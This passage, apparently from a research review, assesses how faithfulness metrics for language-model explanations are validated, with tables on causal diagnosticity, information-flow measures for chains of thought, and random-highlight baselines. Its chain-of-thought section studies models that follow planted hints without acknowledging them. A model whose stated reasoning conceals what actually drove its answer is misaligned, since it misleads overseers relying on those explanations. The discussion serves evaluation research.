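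The table compares FTC with two other faithfulness metrics. Label-rationale association tests whether answers and explanations are similarly robust to noise in the input, and LAS is the leakage-adjusted simulatability score. BERTScore and METEOR measure only how similar an explanation is to a human-written one.

| What the explainer received | FTC | Label-rationale association | LAS | BERTScore | METEOR |
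|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.126 | 0.788 | 0.047 | 0.888 | 0.245 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.200 | 0.561 | −0.035 | 0.885 | 0.233 |
| Photograph only | −0.055 | 0.298 | −0.063 | 0.869 | 0.120 |
| Answer only | −0.245 | 0.630 | 0.068 | 0.865 | 0.097 |

FTC and label-rationale association give the fully informed explainer the highest score. LAS fails because it gives a higher score to the explainer that saw only the answer. Explanations written from the answer alone probably reveal that answer, and Sia and colleagues note that frequent leakage can overwhelm LAS's correction for it.

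But BERTScore and METEOR also rank the fully informed explainer first, although neither uses the model that chose the answer. Hiding the photograph makes an explanation less plausible as well as less faithful. A metric can therefore pass this test by measuring plausibility, so LAS's failure is more informative than the other metrics' success.

### Changing what the model knows

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* compares faithful and unfaithful explanations that are about equally implausible. The researchers edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. For the first copy, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful, and the same sentence with London is not. Both explanations would seem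 absurd to a reader, and they are equally long, so neither plausibility nor length can be used to tell them apart.

*Causal diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs in which the metric gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score. Besides fact checking, the researchers used analogies between cities, questions that need several facts, and counting. One counting question asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, even for a model edited to count a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture.

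In the main experiment, the researchers put the new facts in the prompt and prepared the explanations in advance instead of having the edited models write them. Each cell lists the result for Qwen 2.5 7B first, then Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
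| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Word insertion | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Truncation | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
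| Paraphrase | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No metric was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. The paraphrase test came closest, beating chance significantly in five of its eight results, but its best score was only 0.609. No metric beat chance on the questions that need several facts, but that task had only 200 pairs, so the margin of error is about 7 points and a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

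The scores near zero overstate how badly simulatability and word insertion did. Both were yes-or-no measures here, so they usually gave the two explanations the same score, and ties counted as failures. Counting each tie as half a success would probably bring both metrics close to 0.5, which would make them uninformative rather than systematically wrong. Yes-or-no scoring also hurt the dots test, which scored 0.008 on fact checking with Qwen when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it used the size of the change in probability. Word insertion was probably also at a disadvantage because an explanation prepared in advance is unlikely to mention an adjective that the experimenter inserts later.

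The best results for Qwen on fact checking did not hold when the researchers changed the setup. In one variation, they used MEMIT to edit the facts in the model's weights. In another, they kept the facts in the prompt but let the edited models write the explanations.

| Metric | Main experiment | Facts edited in the weights | Explanations written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.547 |
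| Truncation | 0.752 | 0.484 | 0.504 |
| Dots | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.475 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.478 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.478 | 0.565 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.493 | 0.510 |

Truncation and dots drop to about chance in both variations. They may have done well in the main experiment because the faithful explanation repeated a fact from the prompt almost word for word.

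The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task and treats it as strong agreement. But that figure depends on simulatability and word insertion, which score near zero with both methods. Across the six metrics in the table, the correlation is −0.37. The choice of editing method therefore matters more than the paper suggests, at least for deciding which of these six metrics is best.

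The test also assumes that the edits worked. The researchers checked this by measuring how likely each explanation was under the edited model, since the faithful one should be more likely. It was for nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but for fewer than half of the analogies. If an edited model still gives Paris as the capital, the explanation labeled unfaithful may be the faithful one. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.318 and 0.939 on the analogies are therefore hard to interpret.

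### Putting two models in order

A metric can also be tested on whole models, if there is separate evidence that one writes more faithful chains of thought than the other. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, do this for a set of metrics that track how information gets from the prompt (P) through the chain of thought (C) to the answer (A). They want a chain of thought to have three properties:

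- *Sufficiency* means that the chain of thought determines the answer. They measure it by the entropy H(A | C), which is how uncertain a second model remains about the answer after reading the chain. Lower is better.
- *Completeness* means that the prompt adds little once the chain is known. One measure is the divergence between p(A | P, C) and p(A | C), where the researchers get the second distribution by blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt. Lower is better.
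- *Necessity* means that the answer depends on the chain. One measure, KL-Nec, is the divergence between p(A | P, C) and p(A | P). Higher is better.

They also measure completeness and necessity with gradients. If g_t is how sensitive the answer is to a small change in token t, then

Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the chain of thought) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)

The matching completeness measure puts the prompt's tokens in the numerator, and lower is better.

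The validation used exam questions with planted hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%, so a good metric should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The entropy and gradient measures did. KL-Nec also differed significantly between the models, but in the wrong direction, with DeepSeek's answers depending more on its chain of thought.

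One possible reason is that the hint is in the prompt, so a model can give the hinted answer without writing any reasoning. Removing the chain of thought would then change little, even if the chain said that the answer came from the hint. KL-Nec may correctly measure how much the answer causally depends on the chain of thought and still be a poor guide to whether the text describes the model's reasons.

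The success of the other measures is weak evidence that they track faithfulness, because a metric with no connection to faithfulness has an even chance of putting two models in the right order. Testing many questions makes it more certain that the models differ on the metric, but their differences in size, training or style could be the cause.

Length could be one such cause for Grad-Nec. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens, every token has the same gradient, and the answer is too short to matter. An 800-token chain of thought then gets a Grad-Nec of 0.80, and an 1,800-token chain gets 0.90. Jia and colleagues later use the gradient measures as their main evidence that a new training method makes chains of thought more faithful, so those measures are worth testing on more models and with chains of matched length.

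### Comparing highlights with random ones

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests whether an explanation method beats random highlights of the same size. Diagnosticity assumes that established methods beat random highlights in order to evaluate the metric, whereas ICE assumes the metric is valid. ICE applies to highlights, not to free text.

In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. The probability is 0.72 when only the highlighted words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", are left, and 0.50 when the input is empty. The highlight therefore retains (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the original effect. Two random words might do as well, so the researchers repeat the calculation with 50 random pairs of words. If the highlight beats 46 of them, its *win rate* is 92%. Longer highlights gain no automatic advantage, because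 they are compared with random highlights of the same length.

They tested seven language models. When they deleted the other words, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 English combinations of model, dataset and highlighting method. Most of these 18 combinations used gradient methods. This casts some doubt on the pairs in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, which often used gradient methods to produce the supposedly more faithful highlight. However, that study tested older and smaller models, so its gradient highlights may have been better.

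The win rate also depends on whether the researchers delete the other words or replace them with text from other examples. For one Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, it was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same data, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both win rates and treating a large gap as a sign of uncertainty.

The nearest free-text equivalent of a random highlight is perhaps another model's explanation of the same answer, which Mayne and colleagues used as the control for NSG.

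### A check that can fail

Passing a check is evidence for an explanation only if a false explanation would probably have failed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and an analysis of its internal features suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. The researchers then replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the analysis had been wrong, there would have been no reason to expect that answer.

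A *natural language autoencoder* has a weaker check. One copy of a language model describes an internal state in English, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Šekrst and Geld object that a description only has to identify the state, not describe it correctly, much as a catalogue number can identify a book without revealing what it is about. For instance, the reconstruction could be accurate even if the description claims that the model believes it is being tested, when the state records only that the prompt looks artificial.

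The method's developers at Anthropic also ran tests that could have failed. In one, they changed a description so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, converted both versions into internal states, and used the difference to steer the model, whose outputs changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the model's choice, but argue that the state could be a representation of the instructions and not a belief.

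One part of a metric for free-text explanations has a similar weakness. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine plausibility and faithfulness into a single trustworthiness score, which they apply to medical questions. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, use the faithfulness part on its own and describe it as the average of three scores:

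- The model writes questions based on its explanation, and the score depends on whether the explanation answers them.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and the score depends on whether its prediction changes.
- The model picks out important keywords, a program removes them from the input, and the score depends on whether the model recognizes that it no longer has enough information.

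The first of these doesn't test faithfulness. A model might turn the explanation "his cholesterol is normal" into the question "Is the man's cholesterol normal?" The explanation answers that question whether or not cholesterol affected the diagnosis. An explanation of another patient's diagnosis would answer the questions written from it just as well, so this score would not fall if the experimenter swapped the explanations. An explanation with full marks on this score gets at least 0.33 overall, even if it gets zero on the other two.

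The other two scores can fail, because they depend on how the model responds to a change. The second still has FaithLM's problem that a model may change its answer just because it accepts the rewritten text.

Dhaini and colleagues compared this average with a test adapted from Madsen and colleagues' self-consistency checks, and found that the two gave different results for about half of the explanations. That figure is hard to interpret on its own. They labeled the top quarter of LExT scores as faithful. If the other test labeled 75% of the explanations faithful, the two would have to differ on at least half of them, even if they ranked the explanations in the same order. If it labeled 50% faithful, two unrelated tests would also differ on about half. Cohen's kappa would help separate these cases.

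A more basic problem with using this comparison to judge the metrics is that the models were not explaining their original answers. Dhaini and colleagues selected questions that the models had answered wrongly, then had the models explain the correct answers, which suited their purpose of creating worked examples for prompts. But a justification of the correct answer can't describe how a model reached its original wrong one, so it is unclear what either metric should have measured.

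### Do planted cases resemble ordinary decisions?

Planted cases are simpler than most real ones. In the test about the capital of France, a single false fact determines the answer, and the two explanations name different cities. A real diagnosis may depend on age, chest pain and cholesterol to different degrees, and the worse explanation may only omit the least important factor. A metric that always identifies the better explanation in the capital test could therefore do no better than chance on real diagnoses.

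A metric that fails on easy planted cases will often fail on harder ones too, but planted cases can also be difficult for irrelevant reasons. For example, a truncated explanation may end mid-sentence, and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* acknowledges that the resulting change in probability may partly reflect a model's reaction to odd text. The result can also depend on the version of the test, as when Guided Backpropagation failed one version of the randomization test and passed another. One failure is therefore a good reason to investigate a metric, but only failures on several kinds of planted case justify dropping it.

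The explanations can be unrealistic too. When the edited models wrote their own explanations for the analogy and counting tasks, they often left out the new facts. Preparing explanations in advance avoids this problem, but it means testing the metric on text that the model would not have written.

Cases with several known causes would be closer to ordinary decisions. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* suggests using simple models such as linear regression, where the correct explanation can be read from the formula. An experimenter could go a step further and train a language model to diagnose patients by a formula such as

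risk = 0.6 × age + 0.3 × chest pain + 0.1 × cholesterol

with each factor scaled to run from 0 to 1 and to vary about equally between patients. She could then write explanations of equal length that credit different factors. Crediting age and chest pain should generally score higher than crediting age and cholesterol, and much higher than crediting cholesterol alone. By varying the weights, she could find out how small a difference the metric can detect. A diagnosticity of 0.95 for large differences and 0.55 for small ones would mean that the metric can identify very poor explanations but can't rank good ones.

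She would first need to confirm that the model had learned the formula, probably by changing one factor at a time and watching the answers. Metrics based on concept effects work the same way, so this test would favor them, much as highlights found by removing words favor comprehensiveness. A fair comparison would need some cases where the evidence about the model's reasons comes from its weights rather than its answers.
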